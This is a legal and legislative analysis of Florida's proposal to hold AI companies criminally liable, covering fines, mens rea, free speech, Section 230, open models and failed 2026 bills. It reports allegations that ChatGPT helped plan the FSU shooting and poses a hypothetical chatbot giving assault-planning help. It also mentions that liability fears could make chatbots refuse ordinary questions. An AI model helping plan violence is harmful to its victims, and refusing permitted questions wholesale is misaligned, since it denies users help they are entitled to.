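The US Supreme Court accepted in 1909 that a company can be guilty of a crime, as *Corporations Under Criminal Law* (2022) recounts. The general test has since become very loose. As Dervan (2011) describes it, the test requires only that an employee acted within the scope of his duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Under that test, one low-level employee acting on his own can make the company guilty.

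Florida's appeals courts have also held a company responsible for its employees' criminal acts only if it "authorized or acquiesced in" them. A Florida District Court of Appeal applied this rule in *State v. Municipal Auto Sales, Inc* (1969), where prosecutors alleged that two salesmen had buyers sign a blank contract for a $1,150 Corvair, then gave them a copy with a price almost $400 higher. The court let the charges go ahead because the dealership had allegedly taken the money knowing where it came from.

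Someone below the board and president can give that approval. In *West Valley Estates, Inc. v. State* (1973), a vice-president who ran a land company's Florida operation told a contractor to dredge beyond the limits of a permit, without the board's or the president's knowledge. A Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the company's conviction because the vice-president had acted for the company and within his authority. The court added that his title was not essential.

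If Florida courts applied these rulings to OpenAI, prosecutors would probably not need to prove what Sam Altman knew. Proving what a manager with authority over safety settings knew might be enough. By asking about executives, Uthmeier therefore set a higher standard than Florida law seems to require. His remark that the company "collected the subscription" also recalls the Corvair case, but a company can't learn what a subscriber is planning from a monthly fee.

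A bigger obstacle is that both Florida cases began with an employee who had allegedly broken the law, and nobody has publicly identified such an employee at OpenAI. If a bill treated a chatbot's answers as the acts of an employee, most of Florida's test would be easy to meet, because answering users is the company's business. But the bill would still have to specify whose state of mind counts.

### What the fines would amount to

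Under the general fines statute, most convictions would cost a large AI company almost nothing. The Florida Senate's *Fines* (2024) gives the maximum fine for each grade of offense. The table shows how long a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would take to earn each of those maximums, and some larger fines. The $20 billion is an assumption meant to give a sense of OpenAI's scale. Doubling it would halve every time in the table except the last, which is for a fine of 1% of annual revenue and would always be about 1% of a year.

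| Offense or formula | Maximum fine | Time to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree misdemeanor | $1,000 | Under 2 seconds |
| Third-degree felony | $5,000 | 8 seconds |
| First- or second-degree felony | $10,000 | 16 seconds |
| Life felony | $15,000 | 24 seconds |
| Aggravated white collar crime | $500,000 | 13 minutes |
| Double a victim's $2 million loss | $4 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
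| 1% of yearly revenue (not in current law) | $200 million | 3.7 days |

The $500,000 fine comes from *Fla. Stat. 775.0844* (Public.Law), which covers frauds with many victims and allows a fine of double the gain or loss if that is higher. Doubling the gain would achieve little in a chatbot case, because the company gains at most a subscription fee from one violent user. The loss could matter more, but a court would have to decide whether it includes a dead or injured victim's lost earnings.

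The fines statute also applies only to offenses "other than a capital felony," and first-degree murder is a capital felony in Florida. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. On a plain reading, if a jury convicted OpenAI as a principal to those murders, the judge could not fine it for them under this section. The judge could still order restitution and could fine the company for attempted murder. Fines on six such counts, one for each person wounded, would total $60,000, or about a minute and a half of the assumed revenue.

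Legislators can fix this easily, because the statute allows any higher fine that another law authorizes. Florida's racketeering law already permits fines of up to three times the gross gain or loss, according to Justia's *Criminal penalties and alternative fine* (2007). The racketeering law is also a model for Uthmeier's idea of suspending a company's business. Under that law, a court can revoke an out-of-state corporation's authority to operate in Florida if its board or a managerial agent authorized the racketeering.

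A fine of 1% of revenue for one user's assault would probably face a challenge under the Eighth Amendment, which bans excessive fines. Purdue Pharma did receive more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties this spring over its role in the opioid crisis, according to Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), but that case involved decisions by people at the company over many years.

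### One assault under five standards

The state of mind that prosecutors would have to prove would decide more cases than any other part of the bill.

A man tells a chatbot that his former business partner ruined him and that he wants to put the partner in the hospital. He asks when the partner's gym is quietest and where to aim a baseball bat to break a leg. The chatbot answers both questions. The next evening he breaks the partner's leg, which is aggravated battery, a second-degree felony in Florida.

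Now suppose that any one of three companies ran the chatbot:

- The careful company tested for conversations like this one and promptly fixed the failures it found.
- The delaying company found that its chatbot helped with 4 in every 1,000 such requests. A vice-president postponed the fix to keep a launch date.
- The informed company had a reviewer who read the conversation while it was going on, understood the plan, and let it continue.

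The table gives the likely verdicts, inferred from the usual meaning of each standard because courts have had almost no chance to apply any of them to an AI developer. Ramsden and Loring (2026) describe Florida's investigation of OpenAI as one of the first public attempts by a state to explore such a case.

| What the law requires | Careful company | Delaying company | Informed company |
|---|---|---|---|
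| Nothing (strict liability) | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Negligence | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Recklessness | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Knowledge of the plan | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Intent that the crime happen | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |

Under **strict liability**, the careful company's testing would be irrelevant, and it could argue only that the answers made no difference, perhaps because the gym posts its quiet hours online. Prosecutors would have an easy case, but companies would have little reason to improve, because a company that halved its failures would still face a conviction for each one that remained. The bill could soften the rule by letting a company avoid conviction if it proves that its safeguards were reasonable. In 2012, Florida's Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for drug crimes, under which prosecutors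 need not prove that the accused knew the substance was illegal, but the accused can raise ignorance as a defense.

Under a negligence standard, the jury would decide what a reasonable company would have done, and expert witnesses would argue about what counts as normal testing. This standard is familiar from civil cases but would be new for a Florida crime of this kind. The state's existing offense of culpable negligence requires something close to reckless disregard for other people's safety, much more than carelessness.

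**Recklessness** usually means that the accused knew of a substantial and unjustified risk and ignored it. The postponed fix is strong evidence of this. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a compelling case would probably involve internal documents showing that the company recognized the risks, Prothom Alo reported. He said a prosecutor could win without them in theory, but it would be difficult in practice.

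The delaying company would still have an argument, because the size of the risk depends on how a court counts it. Any one request had a 0.4% chance of getting help, but if 50,000 users a year each made one such request, the chatbot would help 200 of them. Counting across all users would make almost every large company look reckless. A small company whose chatbot helped 10% of 500 such users would help only 50 people, although its product would be far more dangerous. A bill that uses recklessness should say whether to count the risk per request or across all users.

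**Knowledge and intent.** Only the informed company knew about the man's plan, and even its reviewer probably did not want the partner hurt. If the law required intent, as Florida's accomplice instruction does, prosecutors would lose against all three companies. If it required knowledge, the hardest cases would be those where software flagged a conversation but no employee read it. A company might then avoid having employees read flagged conversations, which would make the public less safe. The bill could prevent this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

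Sheppard suggests instead that prosecutors could rely on a "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind, where a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still gives answers that clearly help. This test focuses on the conversation, so it would probably lead to the conviction of all three companies in the example, including the careful one, because the man announced his plan. A company whose user hid his purpose would not be convicted. Sheppard leaves open whom the state would punish and how.

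Experts who spoke to AFP thought negligence and recklessness were the most plausible charges against OpenAI under existing law, but said these are often misdemeanors. In Florida, the fine for a misdemeanor would be at most $1,000 unless the gain or loss was large. Tokson thought a conviction could still seriously damage a company's reputation.

### Free speech

A chatbot's answers are words, so any company charged under the new law would invoke the First Amendment. It would probably start with *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. The chatbot in the example gave facts to a man who had already decided to attack, but it didn't advocate anything, and the attack came a day later.

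Florida's best reply is that *Brandenburg* protects advocacy and was never meant to protect detailed help with a particular crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the relatives of three people murdered in Maryland to sue the publisher of *Hit Man* for aiding and abetting. The murderer had followed the book, a manual for contract killers.

*Rice* gives Uthmeier only limited support. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals and knew that some would use the book. The court suggested that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who could foresee misuse but did not intend to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and it trains ChatGPT to refuse many dangerous requests. The court's decisions also do not bind judges in Florida.

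*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) bears more directly on the choice of a standard. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of messages that frightened her, and Colorado convicted him without proving that he understood how threatening they were. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and required proof of at least recklessness, because people who fear punishment for an innocent mistake may also avoid lawful speech. A company that feared prosecution for negligence might likewise have its chatbot refuse everyone's questions about guns, medicines or locks.

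An older case, *Smith v. California* (1959), is even closer. The Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. A company that runs a chatbot is in some ways like a bookseller with too many books to read. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a bookseller, the company built the system that produces the material.

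If courts treat chatbot answers as protected speech, a law based on strict liability or negligence would probably fail, while a law that required intent would probably survive. It is unclear whether a law that required only recklessness would survive. The Supreme Court accepted recklessness for threats in *Counterman* but has required intent for incitement, and it has never said which rule applies to factual help with a crime.

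Suspending a company's business would raise a separate problem. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, partly because it cut them off from so much lawful speech. A statewide suspension of ChatGPT would similarly restrict access to lawful speech for millions of people who had committed no crime.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

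All of this assumes that a chatbot's answers are speech. The best-known ruling on that question came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims.

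In May 2025 Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words a language model puts together express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company hands decisions to an AI system.

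Goldman criticized the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real question is who is speaking. He also noted that Barrett had written only for herself. FIRE, a free speech group, called the judge's analysis "cursory" in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and argued that she had overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake. On the other side, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a language model's output lacks human intent and comes from statistical methods.

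Goldman's criticism seems right about the words themselves. A state that banned chatbots from criticizing the governor would raise a First Amendment problem, even if no human had chosen the sentences. But that does not settle how much protection a company should get when it is on trial for help its chatbot gave a criminal.

No higher court resolved the dispute. A defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That leaves one trial judge's provisional view, which other judges do not have to follow.

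Conway also treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained about the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, but not where she complained about ideas expressed in it. The bill's drafters could use the same distinction in a criminal law, punishing a company for leaving out safeguards rather than for particular answers. Goldman considers the distinction "illusory" because nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what it tells people. His objection would be strong in the gym example, where the missing safeguard is a refusal to answer.

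Conway also explained that a civil claim for aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong, and that recklessly failing to notice it is not enough. If Florida chose recklessness for its new crime, the state could convict a company of helping an attacker even where the victim could not win a civil aiding-and-abetting claim for the same help. The victim could still sue for negligence, but legislators would have to explain why aiding and abetting should be easier to prove as a crime than as a civil wrong.

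The lawsuits over the Florida State shooting may produce the next rulings. In one, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plan and no obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge who accepted that argument could dismiss the case without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. That question also remains undecided in a California case over a killing. In April a federal judge there refused to pause the case, but he ruled only on its overlap with similar cases in state court, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

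### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually cannot sue a social media company over another user's post.

Section 230 exempts federal criminal law, so it does not stop federal prosecutors from charging online companies. It has no general exemption for state criminal law. It bars liability under any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress had to add a specific exception in 2018 to let states bring certain sex trafficking charges. A new Florida law would therefore not escape Section 230 just because its penalties were criminal. The Florida Supreme Court has read the section broadly, holding in 2001 that it blocked a mother's negligence suit against America Online over a user who had sold child sexual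 abuse material through its chat rooms.

The harder question is whether a chatbot's answer is information that "someone else" provided. A company loses Section 230's protection if it helped create or develop the content. OpenAI's system generates the words in ChatGPT's answers, so the company looks much more like an author than a host. The two legislators who wrote the law, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they do not think it covers generative AI. Their view does not bind courts, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

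Companies could argue that Section 230 protects them because the user supplies the prompt and other people wrote the text from which the model learned. This argument seems weak when a chatbot writes an attack plan tailored to one person, but stronger when it only quotes a web page. It is also hard to combine with a free speech defense, because OpenAI's First Amendment case is strongest if ChatGPT's answers are the company's own expression, while its Section 230 case requires them to be someone else's. A company can avoid choosing between these positions by relying on users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did. Goldman notes that this approach also lets a company deny being a publisher if someone sues it for defamation.

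Uthmeier suggested that the law might extend to social media companies, but that part would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. If an algorithm recommends a post that a criminal wrote, the company has a good argument that somebody else provided the information. Legislators who want the chatbot rules to survive would be wise to leave social media out, or at least put it in a separate section that a court could strike down without affecting the rest.

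### Vague wording

A criminal statute is unconstitutional if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can choose their targets. The phrase "participates in criminal activity" is vulnerable on both grounds. For example, it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot that writes a scammer's email when nothing in the request reveals the scam. An attorney general who had already sued one chatbot company could read the phrase broadly for that company and narrowly for its competitors.

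Vagueness is the easiest of these objections to answer, because better drafting can cure it. A bill could list the crimes it covers and define participation as giving specific help to a user who has revealed a criminal purpose. It could also use the words "aids, abets, counsels," which courts have interpreted for centuries. Requiring prosecutors to prove that the accused knew what it was doing would help here too, because courts tolerate some imprecision in laws with that requirement. If the bill remains unclear, Florida law requires judges to read it in the way most favorable to the accused, so a vague statute could survive in court but be of little use to prosecutors.

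"Practical control" needs the same care, because it could cover both a developer and a business that rents the developer's model. Goldman had a related concern about Conway's decision to let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker. He argued that developers may stop letting other companies build on their models if they risk liability for what those companies build.

### Models that other people have altered

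The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A user can retrain such a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The original developer cannot see the user's conversations, close the user's account or take the model back.

Suppose the man with the baseball bat had used an open model from which a stranger had removed the safeguards. Under the reported terms, the developer could still be liable, because it controlled the design and training and distributed the model. Under strict liability, it would be guilty of helping with the assault. Under negligence, the jury would have to decide whether the developer should have released the model at all, since people predictably remove safeguards from open models. Under a knowledge standard, the developer would almost certainly be innocent.

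One compromise would follow product liability law. In Florida, a manufacturer is strictly liable only if its product reaches the user without substantial change. A bill could likewise make whoever removed a model's safeguards responsible for what the altered model does. But that person may be anonymous or abroad, leaving Florida with nobody to charge. A complete exemption for open models would be worse, because a company could escape the law by publishing a dangerous model and letting others run it.

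A Tennessee bill shows the risk of going too far in the other direction. It would make training some kinds of AI model a felony, so prosecutors would not have to connect the company to any user's crime. The National Law Review argued that developers could face felony charges merely for training models capable of ordinary chat or voice conversation, and that they rarely control how others adapt a model after releasing it.

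Uthmeier's proposal is narrower because a company would be liable only if a chatbot took part in a crime. But the developer of an open model has to decide whether to release it before any crime occurs, and cannot undo the release afterwards. If the bill does not specify what precautions are enough, a cautious developer may conclude that it is only safe to keep its models closed. Rinkerman, who discusses civil and criminal liability for chatbots with a focus on Florida, treats a chatbot's design, operation and output as distinct sources of possible liability. The distinction matters for open models because the developer is responsible for the original design but may have no part in the operation.

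## The AI Bill of Rights and its two failures in 2026

The closest precedent for the September proposal is the AI Bill of Rights, a package of consumer protections that Governor DeSantis wanted the state to require AI companies to provide. The Senate passed it by large margins in March 2026 and again in April, but the House never voted on it.

Legislators filed the package three times, as SB 482, HB 1395 and SB 2-D. Two other members filed narrower bills on companion chatbots, which keep up a personal relationship with their users.

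| Bill | Sponsor | Filed | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 659 | Rep. Christine Hunschofsky (D) | 4 December 2025 | First of three House committees |
| SB 482 | Sen. Tom Leek (R) | 22 December 2025 | Passed the Senate; the House never took it up |
| SB 1344 | Sen. Colleen Burton (R) | 7 January 2026 | First of three Senate committees |
| HB 1395 | Rep. Alex Rizo (R) | 9 January 2026 | First of four House committees |
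| SB 2-D | Sen. Jason Brodeur (R) | 24 April 2026 | Passed the Senate; died in a House subcommittee |

### What SB 482 required

Leek was mainly worried about companion chatbots, which he said are "created to sustain a relationship with a user that may seem real," unlike the bots that answer routine questions on a website (WUSF, *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'*, 2026).

The text that the Florida Senate passed had four main sets of rules:

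- Companies could not let anyone under 18 hold a companion chatbot account without a parent's consent. A parent who agreed could read all of the child's conversations, limit the hours of use, and receive a warning if the child told the chatbot of a wish to harm himself or others.
- Anyone who offered a bot to the public had to tell users that they were not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour after that.
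- AI companies could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless nobody could reasonably link it to a particular person.
- State and local agencies could not buy AI products from companies with certain ties to a "foreign country of concern," such as China or Russia. Companies that wanted a contract had to swear that they had no such ties.

The bill also restricted commercial use of people's AI-generated likenesses. Schools could give children AI teaching tools before sixth grade only in limited cases, such as under staff supervision.

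Despite its name, the bill created few rights. It listed twelve, including protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking whether or not the offender used AI, but another clause barred interpreting the list as creating new ones.

It is debatable whether ChatGPT would have counted as a companion chatbot. The definition covered a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue. It excluded chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or research. That exclusion probably would not have covered ChatGPT, which has many other uses, but OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT does not ask about users' emotions unprompted.

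DeSantis later used the Florida State University shooting to argue for the bill, although it would have done very little about a user like Phoenix Ikner. He was too old for the rules on minors, and he presumably knew without the bill's hourly notice that he was talking to a machine.

### How the state would have enforced it

All of these rules were civil, and SB 482 created no new crime, though a company officer who lied about foreign ties could have faced a perjury charge. The attorney general's department could have collected up to $50,000 for each violation of any of the three rules in the table.

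| Rule | What the department had to prove | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot accounts for minors | A knowing or reckless violation | The department, or the minor for up to $10,000 |
| Notice that the user is talking to a machine | A violation | Only the department |
| Limits on selling personal data | A violation | Only the department |

The $50,000 maximum is five times the fine Florida's general schedule allows for a first-degree felony. If a company recklessly let 1,000 Florida children open accounts without consent, and a court counted each account as one violation, the company could have owed up to $50 million.

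The department could also have given a company 45 days to fix a problem, unless its platform had knowingly disregarded a child's age. If the company fixed the problem to the department's satisfaction, the department could not have sued. A grace period makes sense for a missing notice or consent form but would make little sense for a chatbot that had already helped a gunman, so the drafters of a criminal bill could not copy it unchanged.

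The recklessness standard in the rules on minors is more useful to them. Most senators voted for a bill that let the state collect large penalties from a company that acted recklessly, even if it did not know it was breaking the law. Those senators might still want stronger proof before a court convicts anyone of a crime.

The bill's penalties are nearly the same as those in a 2024 Florida law on children's social media accounts. Both set maximums of $50,000 and $10,000, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). Two tech industry groups sued over the 2024 law, and a federal judge blocked it in June 2025. In November, an appeals court let Florida enforce the law while the appeal continued.

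SB 482 would also have given the department power to subpoena witnesses and documents. If a witness refused to answer for fear of incriminating himself, a judge could order him to testify. Prosecutors could not then use his testimony, or evidence derived from it, against him in a criminal case, except for perjury. Uthmeier could therefore have made it harder to prosecute an OpenAI executive by forcing him to explain the company's safety decisions in a civil inquiry. The company would have gained little protection, because corporations generally have no privilege against self-incrimination.

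The department asked for $987,062 to pay for four more attorneys and two financial investigators, according to the Florida Senate staff analysis of SB 482. The April version was supposed to be identical, but according to its analysis, the department was expected to manage with its existing staff.

### How the House stopped the bill in March

SB 482 had little trouble in the Senate. The Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026), the bill's official history, records a 10-0 vote in Commerce and Tourism on 21 January and an 18-0 vote in Appropriations on 18 February. Appropriations also added the school rules and the 45-day grace period, and exempted theme-park chatbots that talk only about the park.

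The full Senate passed the bill 35-2 on 4 March. Senate President Ben Albritton praised it in the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that people have a right to know whether they are talking to a person or a computer. Republicans Don Gaetz and Erin Grall cast the two votes against it. Grall had wanted a stricter bill that required a parent's permission before a school gave a child access to an AI teaching tool, whereas this one only let parents opt out.

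The 35-2 vote is weaker evidence of support than it appears, because senators could vote for the bill without expecting it to become law. Speaker Daniel Perez had told reporters earlier that day that the federal government should take care of AI, and the House had not held a hearing on its own version. The unanimous committee vote in January is somewhat better evidence, because the House still had seven weeks to act.

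The House received SB 482 on 5 March. House leaders could have referred the bill to a committee or brought it to the floor, but they did neither. When the session ended on 13 March, the bill died "in messages," the stage after one chamber has sent a bill over and before the other has read or referred it.

House leaders sent the companion bill, HB 1395, to four committees, twice as many as SB 482 had in the Senate, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1395* (2026). The first, the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, never heard it. ClickOrlando's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights frozen in Florida House* (2026) reported that with three weeks left, Perez would not say whether the bill would advance. By then the bill would have needed more than one committee hearing a week to reach the floor.

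The House never voted on the AI Bill of Rights, so neither Uthmeier nor anyone else can tell which members would support a different AI bill.

### The narrower bills

HB 659 might have looked easier to pass because it was only five pages long, compared with 33 for SB 482, and left out data sales, government contracts and schools. Hunschofsky, a Democrat from Parkland, wanted to hold companies accountable when they market AI companions to children and teenagers, according to Bustos (2025) in *Florida legislator proposes bill to place 'common-sense guardrails' for AI chatbots*.

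The Florida House's *HB 659* (2026) would have barred companies from running a companion chatbot without a plan to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Companies would also have had to refer suicidal users of any age to the 988 crisis line, offer age verification, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. Several of these rules closely resemble a California law that Senate staff described in their analysis of SB 2-D.

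HB 659 was also more lenient toward companies. Only the attorney general could have enforced it, and he would have had to give a company 30 days to fix a violation before suing, whereas SB 482 would have let him decide whether to offer a grace period.

House leaders sent HB 659 to three committees, and it still died in the first, the Industries & Professional Activities Subcommittee, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 659* (2026). Perez may have objected to any state rules for chatbot companies, however modest, or House Republicans may have had little interest in a Democrat's bill. If Perez's objection was the reason, trimming the AI Bill of Rights would not have saved it.

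Burton's bill, the Florida Senate's *SB 1344* (2026), would have required people to open accounts before using companion chatbots and companies to check users' ages. It died in the Senate's Commerce and Tourism committee, so the House played no part in its failure. The committee had approved Leek's broader bill, SB 482, with no votes against. Senators had probably settled on that bill and saw no need for both.

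### The April special session

After the regular session, Leek said he hoped to revive his bill in a special session, according to WPTV's *Not dead yet* (2026). On 15 April, Governor DeSantis issued a proclamation that added AI and vaccine exemptions to the agenda of a special session he had already called to redraw the state's congressional districts, and moved its opening to 28 April (DeSantis, 2026).

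The proclamation refers generally to harm from AI platforms and the state's duty to protect minors, but does not mention the Florida State shooting. DeSantis raised the shooting on 22 April, the day after Uthmeier announced his criminal investigation of OpenAI. "We see ChatGPT, what they did with this FSU shooting," he said in Jacksonville, according to Florida Phoenix's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting*. He also predicted that voters would ask House members why they were "siding with big tech."

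The agenda covered legislation to protect Floridians "from the dangers of artificial intelligence," so a legislator could probably have filed a bill on criminal penalties for AI companies in addition to the AI Bill of Rights. Uthmeier did not propose such penalties until more than four months later.

Albritton (2026) told senators in *Special Session Update and Planning* that Brodeur, the Senate's president pro tempore, would file a bill identical to SB 482. Brodeur filed SB 2-D on Friday 24 April. The Rules Committee planned to hear it the following Tuesday afternoon, but that day senators withdrew it from the committee, gave it its second and third readings, and passed it 37-1, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026). The Senate passed the bill four days after it was filed, compared with the ten weeks it had taken over SB 482 in the winter.

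Grall cast the only vote against the bill. She objected that parents still had to opt out of school AI tools and that the bill gave individuals no right to sue, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). She was mostly right on the second point, since users could not sue over the hourly notices or the sale of their data, though a child could sue a companion chatbot company for up to $10,000.

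Perez had announced that morning that the House would not take up AI, so senators again knew their vote would probably not produce a law. They passed the AI bill anyway, but dropped the vaccine bill once the House had refused it. That suggests they cared somewhat more about AI, or at least found it an easier vote, since the vaccine bill had passed the Senate only 23-15 in the regular session.

The House received SB 2-D on 28 April, and this time its leaders referred the Senate's bill to a committee, the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, where HB 1395 had died in March. The referral gave the bill no real chance, because Perez had already told members that they could go home after voting on the congressional map the next day. SB 2-D died in the subcommittee on 29 April. So did a linked bill that would have kept information about some investigations of AI companies confidential,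 according to the Florida Senate's *Public Records/Investigations by the Department of Legal Affairs* (2026).

### Perez's reasons

Perez said the House would not take up AI in April for a procedural reason. "There were no bills filed on these policies prior to the start," he said of the House.

The lack of a House bill explains very little, because the House did not need its own once the Senate sent one over that day. Rizo had filed a House bill in January, but it never got a hearing. House members had almost two weeks to file another after DeSantis expanded the agenda, but none did, most likely because they knew what the speaker thought of the proposal.

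His main reason was that AI rules should come from Washington. In a television interview before the special session, he warned against "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence" (Caputo, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*, 2026). He said he also wanted to protect children, but that AI was a national security concern and bigger than any one state (WGCU, *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures*, 2026). He cited President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which sought to limit state AI laws but did not itself override them.

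The concern about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable. Different rules on notices, age checks and data in every state would raise companies' costs, and small companies would struggle most. Fentrice Driskell, then the House Democratic leader, shared the concern, according to WPTV. But the AI Bill of Rights would mostly have required features that a company could build once and offer everywhere, such as parental controls and an hourly reminder.

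Perez also argued that a state law would protect children in only some states. Although that is a good reason for Congress to act, it is a weak argument for waiting, because a Florida law would have covered the state's children in the meantime without preventing Congress from protecting children elsewhere. Leek expected a long wait, and Anna Eskamani, a House Democrat, told reporters that the federal government was "not going to move on it."

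A sponsor of Uthmeier's proposal would face the same argument, since criminal penalties that vary by state would also create a patchwork. But the sponsor would have a better answer than Leek did, because states have always written most of the criminal law on violence within their borders.

It is unclear how much of Perez's resistance was about AI. He and DeSantis had been feuding since Perez became speaker, and he rejected the governor's vaccine bill in the same announcement. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the White House had also contacted him about opposing the AI bill, although a source close to House leaders said he already opposed it. But his position on federal leadership stayed much the same from March to April, and the incoming speaker, Sam Garrison, publicly agreed with it.

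News outlets disagree about whether Perez set any limit on waiting for Congress. The Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* quoted him as saying that if Congress did nothing, "ultimately the state's got to do what we have to do." But WGCU attributed an earlier part of the same quotation to Garrison, and WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill* later reported that Garrison had said the state might have to act, so the words are probably his. The attribution matters because Garrison became speaker in November and has since urged the House to treat the dangers of AI with urgency, according to *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026).

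### DeSantis's reply

DeSantis argued that waiting for Congress meant having no rules at all, because "big tech won't let Congress do anything." He had been making the case for state action since the winter. At a February discussion in Sarasota, he said "Count me out on that" as he criticized people who welcome the idea of AI displacing humans and running society.

By April DeSantis was mostly attacking House Republicans. An hour before the special session opened, he released a 30-second video that called tech billionaires "the new digital Epsteins," after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and asked whether legislators would vote for the billionaires or for the public. After Perez spoke, DeSantis accused House Republicans of protecting the "Big Tech cartel" and complained that not one of them "could even be bothered to file a bill" (Costeines, 2026, *'Political Shenanigans'*).

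He was right that nobody had filed a bill, but the campaign did not change the outcome and may have annoyed some of the people whose support he needed. Grall, a Republican who thought the bill protected children too little, called it "despicable" that advertising for the bill portrayed its opponents as Epstein sympathizers.

DeSantis also had few ways to punish the House. He could not run for governor again, and a governor can veto only bills that pass, so he could not use a veto to revive one that a speaker had ignored. Uthmeier has even less formal power over legislators than DeSantis had.

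Brodeur told Mitchell that the bill was "probably dead" for now, though he expected the Legislature to deal with AI every year. Supporters, including parents who had lost children, kept pressing for another vote. The next special session, on the state budget, opened in May without AI on its announced agenda. A Republican operative suggested to Mitchell that DeSantis could wait until November, when Perez would no longer be speaker, and then call legislators back for a third attempt. DeSantis had not done so by 6 December.

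## An AI crime law that passed: HB 1159 on child sexual abuse material

The Florida House, which refused to vote on the AI Bill of Rights, passed HB 1159 on 3 March 2026 with no votes against. DeSantis signed it on 31 March. Among other things, the law made it a second-degree felony to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Its section on these images is aimed at the people who make and share them, and does not mention the companies whose software produces them.

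Only about two of the bill's 87 pages define computer-generated images and set penalties for them. Much of the rest raises the penalties for crimes against real children or replaces the term "child pornography" throughout the state's statutes, and one section covers sex with animals. The votes for HB 1159 are therefore weak evidence of what legislators think about AI.

### How it passed

Rep. Berny Jacques, a Republican, filed HB 1159 on 7 January, two days before Rizo filed the House version of the AI Bill of Rights. Nine other members co-introduced it, including the Democrats Kimberly Daniels and Johanna López. Sen. Jonathan Martin, a Republican, filed the companion bill, SB 1750, on 9 January.

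House leaders sent Jacques's bill to three committees, according to its official history, the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 1159* (2026). The Criminal Justice Subcommittee approved it on 5 February, the Justice Budget Subcommittee a week later, and the Judiciary Committee on 26 February by a vote of 19-0. The full House passed it 105-0 on 3 March.

Martin's bill had meanwhile cleared its Senate committees 8-0, 8-0 and 18-0, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 1750* (2026). That let senators take up the House bill in its place on 9 March and pass it 37-0 the same day. The law took effect on 1 July.

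The only objection in the published accounts was to mandatory minimum sentences, which stop a judge from going below a set prison term. Rep. Michael Gottlieb, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, opposed increasing them on principle but recognized the bill's purpose, according to Citizen Portal's *Panel approves tougher penalties for child‑sex offenses* (2026). That account is an AI-written summary of the hearing and may omit other objections.

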